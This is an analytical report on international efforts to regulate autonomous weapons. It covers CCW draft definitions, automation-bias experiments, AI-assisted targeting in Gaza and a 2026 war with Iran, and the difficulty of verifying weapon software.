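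**Types of target.** The December draft includes target types among the limits on an operation and separately restricts use to "military objects". The second restriction had disappeared by July 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed limiting targets to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A truck or bus borrowed by the military may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon detects it. The ICRC also proposed banning weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, or whose target profile represents people, because of the risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers.

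States should limit how long and where the weapon operates, and the December draft adds a "defined perimeter". The draft gives no figures, so limits of a month and a whole province would formally comply. But once a commander sets the limits for a mission, they are exact.

The December draft covers the number of engagements, meaning how many attacks a weapon may make by itself. The chair's later suggestions left this out, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored. The ICRC rightly denied that the number was redundant. A munition with one warhead can carry out only one mistaken attack, while a gun with a full magazine can carry out many in the same area and period.

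The system must not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. In the last week the chair replaced adverbs such as "significantly" with "material", a standard that the United Kingdom considers more familiar to lawyers who review weapons. When joining the consensus, Turkey said that paragraph 36(d) of the report allows autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised. Navigating around a hill is harmless, but if "self-protection" lets a drone attack whatever shoots at it, the drone may acquire a target that no commander considered.

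The December draft requires that people be able to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner" "and/or" that the weapon be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A state could therefore comply by fitting a timer and no stop command. This suits a weapon that has to work despite radio jamming, but with only a thirty-minute timer, nobody could stop the weapon if a civilian bus arrived in the second minute.

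**Responsible chain of command.** Weapons must operate under the command of people who are accountable for them, and a human must assess the legal obligations, especially the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. This measure identifies who has the duty but, unlike a time limit, does not by itself restrict what the weapon does.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report also no longer refers to design and development, and it covers only international humanitarian law rather than all international law, as earlier drafts did. Omitting design matters most for enforcement, because engineers decide early whether a weapon has a stop command and what it records. The report still includes measures for various stages of a weapon's life, as the chair told the United Nations meeting a week later.

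### What became of four technical terms

The December 2025 draft has none of the words predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, although Brazil claimed that every earlier version contained them. They were back in paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft, as the ICRC's working paper confirms. The chair then proposed removing "adequately" from before "predictable" and extending predictability from the weapon's operation to its effects. On 3 September he told delegates that he had kept the disputed terms and clarified them, according to the United Nations transcript. The next day the group adopted a report without any of the four.

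Pakistan had given the group the clearest explanation of what each term was for. A commander can judge a weapon's effects beforehand only if its behaviour is predictable, and that judgement is useful only if the weapon is reliable enough to behave consistently as predicted. Afterwards, investigators need traceability and explainability to establish what happened and who was responsible. When Turkey argued that the law on individual responsibility for such engagements was unsettled, the chair replied that this was why the draft contained terms such as traceability.

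Russia said it did not know what the concepts meant in practice, and the United Arab Emirates said the concepts had no agreed legal or technical definition. Turkey objected that no complex system can be absolutely predictable and wanted the word "adequately" restored, which Australia and Singapore supported. According to another United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom explained that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, not to finding an accountable person. It suggested keeping only "explainable".

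These reasons justified defining the terms, which Russia had offered to help do, but not deleting them. Drafters could define predictability as a maximum rate of wrong engagements in stated conditions, and traceability as a duty to keep an engagement record. The American proposal would have kept reliability as a property for states to assess in tests. By the chair's account, the remaining requirement is that the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances "can be understood". This covers part of what predictability was meant to ensure, but gives investigators much less to work with after an attack.

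### What an outsider could observe

The table assumes an inspector who has access to the weapon, its settings and its records.

| Measure | What the inspector could observe | What depends on a state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | The stored target profile and the mission order | Whether the commander reasonably expected such objects to be military |
| Duration and area | Settings before launch and the flight log | Whether anyone considered who might enter the area |
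| Number of engagements | The setting and the shots fired | Very little |
| Mission parameters | Differences between settings at launch and at the end | Whether a person who approved a change understood it |
| Deactivation | A working stop command or timer in a trial | Whether the operator recognised the need to stop |
| Chain of command | Names, orders and times of approval | Whether the commander actually weighed the law |
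| Effects that people can understand | Test results, manuals and training records | What the operator understood and expected that day |

Measures that set a numerical limit or require a switch are the easiest to enforce, but they are incomplete, because a crew can respect every limit and still attack a crowded street. Dropping the mental part of human control would therefore leave out the judgements that matter most under IHL. A rule can instead require outward signs of judgement, for example by making the commander record before launch what civilians are likely to be in the area and why the attack is still lawful. An inspector could not prove that the commander believed the entry, but could compare it with the information available at the time.

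### Four hard cases

Definitions that sound clear in the abstract often fail when applied to particular weapons. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026), compiled at the UN's disarmament research institute, contains realistic situations for testing definitions in this way. The four situations below are simpler and distinguish the rival standards fairly well.

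A ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles falls under paragraph 25 if it can also kill people, for instance by hitting a crewed aircraft, whatever its designers intended. It does not meet a strict requirement for human control over each attack, because nobody approves each shot. Singapore cited air defence when it opposed a proposal that people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation", arguing that threats arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. The gun can still satisfy the ICRC's test of control over effects if the crew activates it only when the surrounding sky and sea are clear.

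In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx, an automated gun, shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The two crew members ejected. Investigators found that an officer had ordered fire while the aircraft was still in the gun's range. The human control that mattered was the decision about when to give that order. Campaigners who want human control over "individual attacks" could accommodate such guns by treating a whole period of activation as one attack, but that would make the requirement much weaker.

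Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search a square two kilometres wide for thirty minutes and strike any air-defence radar. By the chair's explanation, this is an autonomous weapon because the commander has chosen a category of target and the machine will choose the specific object. If the crew had instead identified a particular convoy and ordered an attack on it, the target would be a specific group, and the system would apparently fall outside the definition in that use. But the chair also insists that capability matters, which suggests the munition would still be an autonomous weapon if it could also hunt by category.

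An inspector could confirm the limits on target, area and duration from the mission settings. Those limits may be enough in an empty valley. But a bus moving through a town at 40 kilometres an hour crosses the area in three minutes, so a check at launch is a poor guide to who will be there twenty minutes later. Tracking would then require a supervisor with a working stop command or software that reliably holds fire near civilians. The US phrase could support either answer, depending on what its user considers appropriate.

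Suppose a border camera sends images to software, which passes coordinates to a rocket launcher that can fire without approval. Together they meet paragraph 25. Under the December wording, the camera would belong to the system only if it was functionally integrated with the launcher, while under the final wording they need only operate together. Tracing an attack through these components is harder, because the camera's operator may not know that a launcher is connected, and the launcher's crew may see coordinates but no picture. A workable rule would make one commander responsible for each combination of components and require a log of which components took part in an attack.

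Suppose software proposes forty vehicles as targets, an operator approves them all in two minutes, and drones fly to each one. If the operator has "determined" the targets, the list looks like a specific group, and the drones may fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. But the operator had an average of only three seconds per vehicle. Whether the operator determined the targets or merely accepted the software's choices depends on what the operator was thinking, which makes the legal boundary hard to check.

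A state could exploit a vague requirement for human control by adding an approval button to a system that otherwise chooses its own targets. Drafters could make this harder by requiring separate evidence for each target, a recorded human decision on each, and an expiry time after which someone must check the target again. An inspector could verify all three from records. The requirements should also apply to decision-support systems, because people in a targeted vehicle face the same risk whether or not the drone counts as autonomous.

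## Whether people use the control they are given

Requiring a person to approve each attack protects nobody if that person can't judge the proposal or doesn't try to. Experiments and wartime reports both describe cases of this. The time, information and orders that operators receive seem to matter at least as much as their character.

### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It causes errors of commission, in which an operator follows wrong advice, for instance by approving a strike on a bus that the software labelled a radar truck. It also causes errors of omission, in which the operator misses something because the software gave no alert.

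People can also distrust software too much, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Training operators to doubt their software is therefore not a safe remedy by itself.

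Better software may make people check its output less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. People probably learn from a long run of correct advice that checking is a waste of effort. They also rely more on the machine when they are short of time or the task is difficult. According to a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues also cite, the best interface designs make users question the output and verify it independently, while explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

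### Experiments on identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the first large experiment on this in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten timed ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

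Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with a modest amount and 16% for those with the most. Harder rounds raised the rate by about three percentage points.

These figures count switches towards both right and wrong advice, so they measure reliance rather than error. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have scored 50%, which gave many of them good reason to take advice from any source.

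In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. This time they counted errors, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%. Those rates include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the predicted rates, adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

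Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, which they describe as keeping one's own answer against correct advice, in about 45% of trials in both groups. That figure is probably far too high. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and a 44% chance of AI advice, we would expect about 519 easy rounds with advice, and they report 516 trials. The count therefore seems to include every easy round with AI advice, even those where the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

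Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the source of advice as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to accuracy. Soldiers who have learned to rely on test results are vulnerable if the results are wrong or out of date.

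Neither experiment can show how often officers approve wrong targets in war. The cadets typically finished in twelve minutes, too soon to grow tired. They worked for a tiny course bonus, and no lives depended on their answers. Few of them can have had as much practice at reading intelligence as an experienced officer. The design could not detect errors of omission. It also differs from real targeting in two ways that probably make automation bias look rarer than it is. The AI's advice was wrong about half the time, whereas software in service would be right often enough for users to stop checking. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while targeting software usually shows its proposal first.

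A language model that summarises intelligence reports may leave out a fact, and a reader can discover the omission only by going back to the reports. That is harder than comparing a wing with a guide, as a cadet can do. Kahn and colleagues want further experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, and experiments on summaries would be just as useful.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

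During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. In both cases, Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated decision aid and worsened because the units routinely defaulted to automated settings.

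The shootings show that trained crews can act on a wrong identification even when lives are at stake. But two accidents are too few to establish an error rate, and they don't separate the crews' psychology from other causes. If an army's procedures require crews to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, a crew that does so is following orders. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction and attribute such failures to decisions higher up, so better operator training would not correct them.

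### Target recommendations in Gaza

The best-known report of hurried approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to identify suspected fighters in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects early in the war. Some said they spent about twenty seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though the army's own sample check had reportedly found the system wrong in about 10% of cases. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people wrongly marked as suspects.

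The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the first reports. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say it is "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide, and they think the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were prepared to accept.

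Outsiders cannot tell which version is right without the records. But the two versions disagree more about who caused the danger to civilians than about the danger itself. If commanders knowingly accepted a 10% error rate, even a careful operator who followed the rules would have approved wrong targets. A longer review would have helped only if the reviewer had the authority to demand better evidence.

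### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States used AI-assisted targeting on a larger scale when it and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of targets struck at more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and combines imagery, radar data and intelligence reports. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The system also includes Anthropic's language model Claude, but accounts differ on whether Claude helped propose targets or only summarised documents.

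On the first morning, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. The US military had listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report.

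*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people for the strike on a school in Iran, although early suspicion had fallen on AI. They said the compound had probably been on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and that human analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have requested a software comparison of old and new satellite images. Nobody could tell Albergotti whether they had requested one.

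Later reports suggest that people and software both failed. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* notes that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's own target-development platform. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays an October Bloomberg report that drew on people involved in the internal review. They said that Maven had recommended the school site for attack, that some staff at US Central Command, which runs the war, had trusted its recommendations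 too much, and that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site.

If these accounts are right, the military accepted the software's recommendation and dismissed its warnings. People in a hurry may act on whichever output lets them proceed, which would explain both choices better than automation bias or undue distrust does. If so, a warning they can click away offers little protection.

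The evidence that a US strike hit the school is strong. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that one did, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. CNN reported that the military's own first assessments also pointed to US responsibility. In late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, so it is not known what the reviewers saw or how long they looked. The retired general David Petraeus said that month that he believed a human had made the final call. He is probably right, but it is still unclear whether that person was in a position to make it well.

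### How many hours a review takes

The Decoder reports that the software suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. At twenty seconds each, one person could review them all in about five and a half hours, within a single shift. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 167 hours. To finish within a day, a force would need seven reviewers at work around the clock, which means 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Requiring two people to review every target independently would double this to 42.

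A large military can spare the people to check its software's output. Kahn and colleagues cite research on a US Army corps that used Maven before the war. With twenty people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army that saves so many staff could assign a few dozen of them to check what the software produces.

A force can add reviewers more easily than senior commanders. One officer who had to approve all 1,000 targets in 24 hours, without sleeping, would have about 86 seconds for each. That officer would have to rely almost entirely on the reviewers' work, unless the force divided the approvals among many officers or attacked fewer targets.

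Ten minutes is also an arbitrary figure. It may be plenty of time to review a tank in a desert, but it would not have been enough at Minab if the reviewer had only the outdated file, because even an hour with that file would not have revealed the school.

### Requirements that would make review real

States have begun to acknowledge automation bias in their texts. The expert group's draft of May 2025 directs them to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", and the US-led Political Declaration calls for training against it, but neither text gives an examiner anything to measure. The West Point results give some support to training, although they don't show that training caused the cadets' lower error rate.

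A testable rule could require that the reviewer have at least a recent, dated image, a source the software had not used, and a list of nearby civilian buildings for each review. Where time allows, reviewers should record their own identification before they see the software's, as the participants in the experiments did. The software should lock the approval button once a target's expiry time has passed, and any override by a senior officer should go into the engagement record. A minimum review time is useful only alongside these requirements, since an operator can wait out the time without opening the file.

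Workload limits can be calculated from the time a review takes. If each review takes ten minutes, one person can complete six an hour and fewer than 48 in an eight-hour shift with breaks. If a force's records show 300 approvals by one reviewer in a shift, the force has broken the workload limit, whatever the reviewer was thinking, and it would be unfair to blame the reviewer alone.

Forces should also measure how often reviewers reject proposals. If sample checks show that ten in every hundred proposals are wrong but reviewers reject only one in a hundred, at least nine wrong targets per hundred proposals are getting through. Without a separate estimate of the software's error rate, a low rejection rate could mean either that reviewers are careless or that the software is rarely wrong. A quota for rejections would be even worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct targets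 at random.

A force could get a more informative measure by mixing proposals it knows to be wrong into reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. Airport security uses a similar method, sometimes showing screeners computer-generated images of weapons among the real luggage. The force could also add proposals it knows to be right, to measure undue distrust. Such tests would have to run in exercises, or with a safeguard that made it impossible for a test item to reach a weapon.

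### When delay costs lives

Armed forces object that slow approval can also get people killed. A missile launcher that escapes during a ten-minute review may fire on a city, and soldiers under attack can't wait for two analysts to agree. A rule requiring a ten-minute review would prevent a battery from defending itself against an incoming missile. According to a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days.

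But the objection applies more to some targets than others. According to Albergotti, the compound in Minab was a fixed site on a list drawn up over decades. In most such cases, taking ten more minutes, or even a day, would have lost little, except perhaps the chance to strike many sites at once before the enemy could react. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that these systems mainly serve to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

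Supporters of AI targeting also argue that it could make each strike more accurate. Albergotti compares it to self-driving cars, which still have accidents but fewer than human drivers. But Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the system's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. The software has no doubt improved since. Even so, if AI halves the share of strikes that go wrong while the number of strikes quadruples, twice as many strikes will go wrong.

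A workable rule would tie the length of review to the time available. Fixed sites would always get the full review. A commander facing an imminent attack could use a shorter one, within preset limits on area and target type. Since commanders would be tempted to call every target urgent, the force should have to report what share of its strikes used the shorter review.

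## Why autonomy is hard to verify before use

A state can staff its review desks generously and still own drones that are able to attack without them. Its neighbours would want to find that out before a war. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who both support a ban on autonomous weapons, have long held that no inspection could tell them. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, called it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, gave the reasoning in full:

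1. The same vehicle can attack on an operator's command or by itself.
2. The difference lies in the control software.
3. Armed forces will not let foreign inspectors read that software.
4. Even if they did, they could load another version once the inspectors had left.

An inspection cannot prove that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode if secrecy limits what inspectors can see or if the software can be quickly replaced. A verification scheme therefore has to overcome both obstacles. Inspectors can prove that an autonomous mode exists by finding one, but a state that gives up such weapons wants to know that its rivals have none.

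### One vehicle, two modes

Most modern armed drones fit the first two premises. A remotely operated drone already has a camera, a computer and a warhead, and Gubrud and Altmann warned that converting it could be as simple as throwing a software switch. One exception is a munition with no radio receiver or other link. It cannot take orders after launch, so its hardware shows that it either flies to preset coordinates or finds its own target.

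Inspectors could also search for AI chips, as Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes in *AI Verification*. These chips carry out many simple calculations in parallel, so they process images quickly. Searching for them would expose fewer secrets than reading code. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and may be good enough for a small drone. The caution is justified, since the Harpy hunts radars without modern AI. Finding a chip also proves little, since a drone may need one to navigate or to stay locked on to a target its operator chose. The check is most useful for deciding which large vehicles to inspect more closely.

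### Opening only part of the software

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress had set up, judged that a ban on autonomous weapons could not work because nobody could verify compliance. According to NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, states would have to give foreign inspectors short-notice access to the underlying code, and few would accept the risk to their weapons' security. This fear is reasonable, since anyone who reads a drone's recognition software may learn how to fool it. Turkey's refusal in September 2026 to share source code fits the prediction. So does an older case described in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), in which the United States rejected a verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention out of concern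 for proprietary information.

Mittelsteadt replies that inspectors don't need all the code. Suppose the rule is that a drone must not fire without a human command. The inspectors would examine only the subsystem that releases the weapon, and trace every route by which an instruction to fire can reach it. Navigation, sensors and the operating system would stay closed, and the inspectors would assume that they contain AI. The drone fails if a closed part can send the instruction, and passes if a short, readable program stands in between and lets through only instructions from an authenticated human source. Even with full access, engineers often cannot work out how a trained neural network reaches its outputs, but this method requires inspectors to know only whether those outputs can set off the weapon.

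Few existing weapons could pass such an inspection because, as Mittelsteadt concedes, their subsystems are too interconnected. States would have to design new weapons around the checkpoint and accept some loss of speed and some risk from hackers. Authentication also proves only that a command carried the right key, so a computer at the ground station could hold the operator's key and approve every attack automatically. Mittelsteadt also allows for a checkpoint that accepts target coordinates from an AI but blocks its instruction to fire. A drone with this checkpoint would pass even if its operator approved coordinates without being able to judge them.

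### Software that changes after the inspectors leave

Replacing software is the harder problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a state can update software faster and on a larger scale than it can build missiles. Verification has never had to be perfect, but Paul Nitze, an American official quoted by Mittelsteadt, wanted it to catch any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond. A secret missile programme takes years, which leaves time to notice it, but a state that had quietly prepared a second version of its drone software could perhaps load it across a fleet within days.

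One remedy uses a hash, a short code computed from a file. If any part of the file changes, the hash changes too. Inspectors who have approved a program can record its hash and compute it again on a later visit. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device on the weapon that regularly computes the hash and broadcasts it.

Computer engineers already have a more developed form of this, called remote attestation. As *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains, it starts from a small piece of start-up code that nobody can alter. That code checks the next program before handing control to it. In a typical design, each program then hashes the one after it, and a protected part of the chip stores the hashes. When an outside verifier sends a request, the chip signs the hashes with a secret key, and the verifier compares them with those of the approved software.

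*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes remote attestation as a way to prove to an outsider that a small drone's software has not been altered. It also lists known attacks, including bypassing the start-up check, replaying an old but valid report, and compromising the infrastructure that issues the reports. Civilian security mostly protects a drone's owner against intruders, but under a treaty the suspect would be the owner, which could tamper with the drone in its own workshops for years.

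Even flawless attestation would show only that a particular chip was running a particular program. Someone would still have to read the program to know what it does, which brings back the secrecy problem. Attestation also would not reveal a second computer with its own connection to the warhead. Each legitimate update would need new approval, and a drone cannot send an attestation while it keeps radio silence in combat.

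Cryptographers can, in principle, prove that a given model produced a given output without revealing the model. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which one such proof, for a language model with 13 billion parameters, took 803 seconds on a data-centre chip. A drone's recognition model is far smaller, but so is its processor, and the drone may have to handle many images a second.

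*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* are proposed tamper-resistant devices that would let outsiders check how AI chips in data centres are used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests adapting them to military systems but calls the idea "still quite speculative". A state could stop the verification at any moment and break its commitments. The arrangement might still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind. A sudden stop in verification would warn the other side, but would not reveal whether the state had changed its software or merely wanted privacy.

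### Limits that inspectors can see

Since software is so hard to check, a treaty could regulate the vehicle instead, most simply by banning every armed vehicle without a crew. Altmann notes that inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and weapon mounts under the wings. But when he wrote, about 40 countries owned armed uncrewed aircraft and around 30 were making or developing them, and he accepted that countries would not give them up soon. According to Kallenborn, Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones. Visible signs that a vehicle is armed have also become less reliable, because soldiers can strap a grenade to a civilian quadcopter minutes before using it.

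Altmann thinks a ban covering only autonomous weapons is still politically possible because armed forces do not yet depend on them, though he warned that the opportunity might close within a few years. He wrote in 2024 that weapons which search an area for targets did not yet exist, apart from possible early models in Libya and Ukraine, but the Harpy makes that doubtful even for 2024.

CNAS suggests narrower limits on features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance and payload. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, whatever warhead they carried, because a missile was easier to verify than its payload. If a treaty limited small armed drones to twelve minutes of flight, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour could travel no more than 20 kilometres, and it could not circle a town for an hour. Inspectors could estimate its endurance from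 the battery and a test flight. The limit would reduce the harm from a hidden autonomous mode even if nobody found the mode. However, it would restrict remotely operated drones just as much, so states would lose a capability that the treaty was meant to allow.

A treaty could also require every armed drone to carry a working communication link. Inspectors could confirm that the receiver was there, but not that an operator would use it. Armies would also have a strong reason to prepare to attack without the link, because an enemy could jam it.

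### Test programmes and witnessed trials

States might reveal violations earlier, during development. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing in fully autonomous operation, which would be hard to hide on a large scale. Their *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* adds that national intelligence should reveal any violation big enough to pose a significant strategic threat.

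This is plausible for a swarm of several hundred aircraft or a fleet of uncrewed warships, but much less so for one small munition. Developers can do much of the work in simulation and present the remaining flight tests as ordinary trials of a remotely operated drone. A satellite image may show the drone hitting a truck but not whether a person chose the target. Kallenborn mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

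Altmann also wants states to admit observers to military exercises, as European states have agreed to do under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building rules. Inspectors could go further and pick a munition at random from a store, launch it towards a dummy radar truck and cut its communication link. If it attacks a target that nobody selected, it has an autonomous mode. If it turns back, it may still have one that somebody has switched off.

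Trials are better at showing that a safeguard works. If inspectors test 30 randomly chosen munitions and all of them obey a stop command, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten in the stockpile would fail the same test. The result holds only for the software and conditions of the trial, so a later update or heavy jamming could invalidate it.

### Small models and decision-support software

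Proposals for international agreements on AI often start from data centres, the buildings that house thousands of AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expects verifying the locations of large data centres to be straightforward, because intelligence agencies probably know them already. Locating data centres helps to enforce limits on training the largest models, but it gives inspectors very little information about the software in a drone. An image-recognition model with ten million parameters takes up 20 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. A small team can train one on a few chips, and an army can copy it from a memory card to every drone it owns.

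Decision-support software gives inspectors even less to inspect. A program that ranks targets needs no vehicle or warhead of its own, and it can run on the same servers as a program that plans deliveries. If a crewed aircraft carries out the strike, the attack itself does not reveal that software proposed it. Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, place such software in a grey zone between AI-enabled weapons and military uses of civilian AI, such as logistics. They question how useful physical controls would be and see better short-term prospects for voluntary measures, such as published national policies and common standards, though they admit these may be hard to verify and enforce. They also suggest extending legal reviews to decision-support software. Each state would then examine its own programs,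 but outsiders would still have to rely on the state's account of the result.

### What nuclear inspectors can measure

Nuclear inspectors once faced a similar problem. The 1987 INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). The two missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector, and the Soviet Union did not have to reveal how its warheads worked. Inspectors of civilian nuclear plants can similarly measure uranium enrichment, which must be much higher for weapons than for power stations. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a forbidden computation leaves no such physical trace.

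Mittelsteadt's nearest equivalent is a sensor on the weapon that detects the faint radiation a computer emits when it runs code. An unusual pattern could reveal that someone had changed the program. But the sensor would need an approved program's pattern for comparison, and it couldn't detect an autonomous mode until someone switched it on.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker systems did fail. International inspectors focused on the sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite their visits. Governments then strengthened the inspections. Baker concludes that states should start with a limited verification system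 for AI that they can expand quickly, and should develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets.

The advice to start small suits autonomous weapons, because inspectors could begin by checking stop commands and flight endurance. The optimism about the technology does not carry over, because Baker considers only the training of models on thousands of specialised chips. A hidden program on a drone is more like one of Iraq's undeclared sites, but inspectors would have no building to look for.

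Physical measurement also depends on continued consent. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Russia and the United States both said they would respect the limits on warheads, but neither could inspect the other's forces to confirm it.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Even after an attack, investigators can struggle to establish whether a weapon acted autonomously. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Kargu-2, a Turkish-made loitering munition, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. Kallenborn cites the case as evidence that autonomous weapons are not science fiction. But "remotely engaged" could equally describe a strike that an operator commanded. Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2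 in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could field the technology. Altmann says only that early autonomous models "may have been used" in Libya.

The dispute is about whether an operator selected the soldiers and ordered the attack. Kallenborn describes several clues that could help in such cases. A drone might react faster than a person could, or a large group of drones might adapt to events in ways individual operators could hardly coordinate. Wreckage might contain flight logs or images, or lack a receiver for remote commands.

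Each clue that a weapon acted autonomously either has another explanation or may be missing. For example, many drones in the air at once may be following preset satellite-navigation routes. A military drone may encrypt its data or destroy itself, and investigators rarely have an intact copy for comparison. Finding a receiver in the wreckage would not settle the Kargu-2 case, because a munition with two modes carries one in either mode. Without a trustworthy engagement record, neither side could easily show whether Turkey's denial was true.

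### The 2021 verdict in 2026

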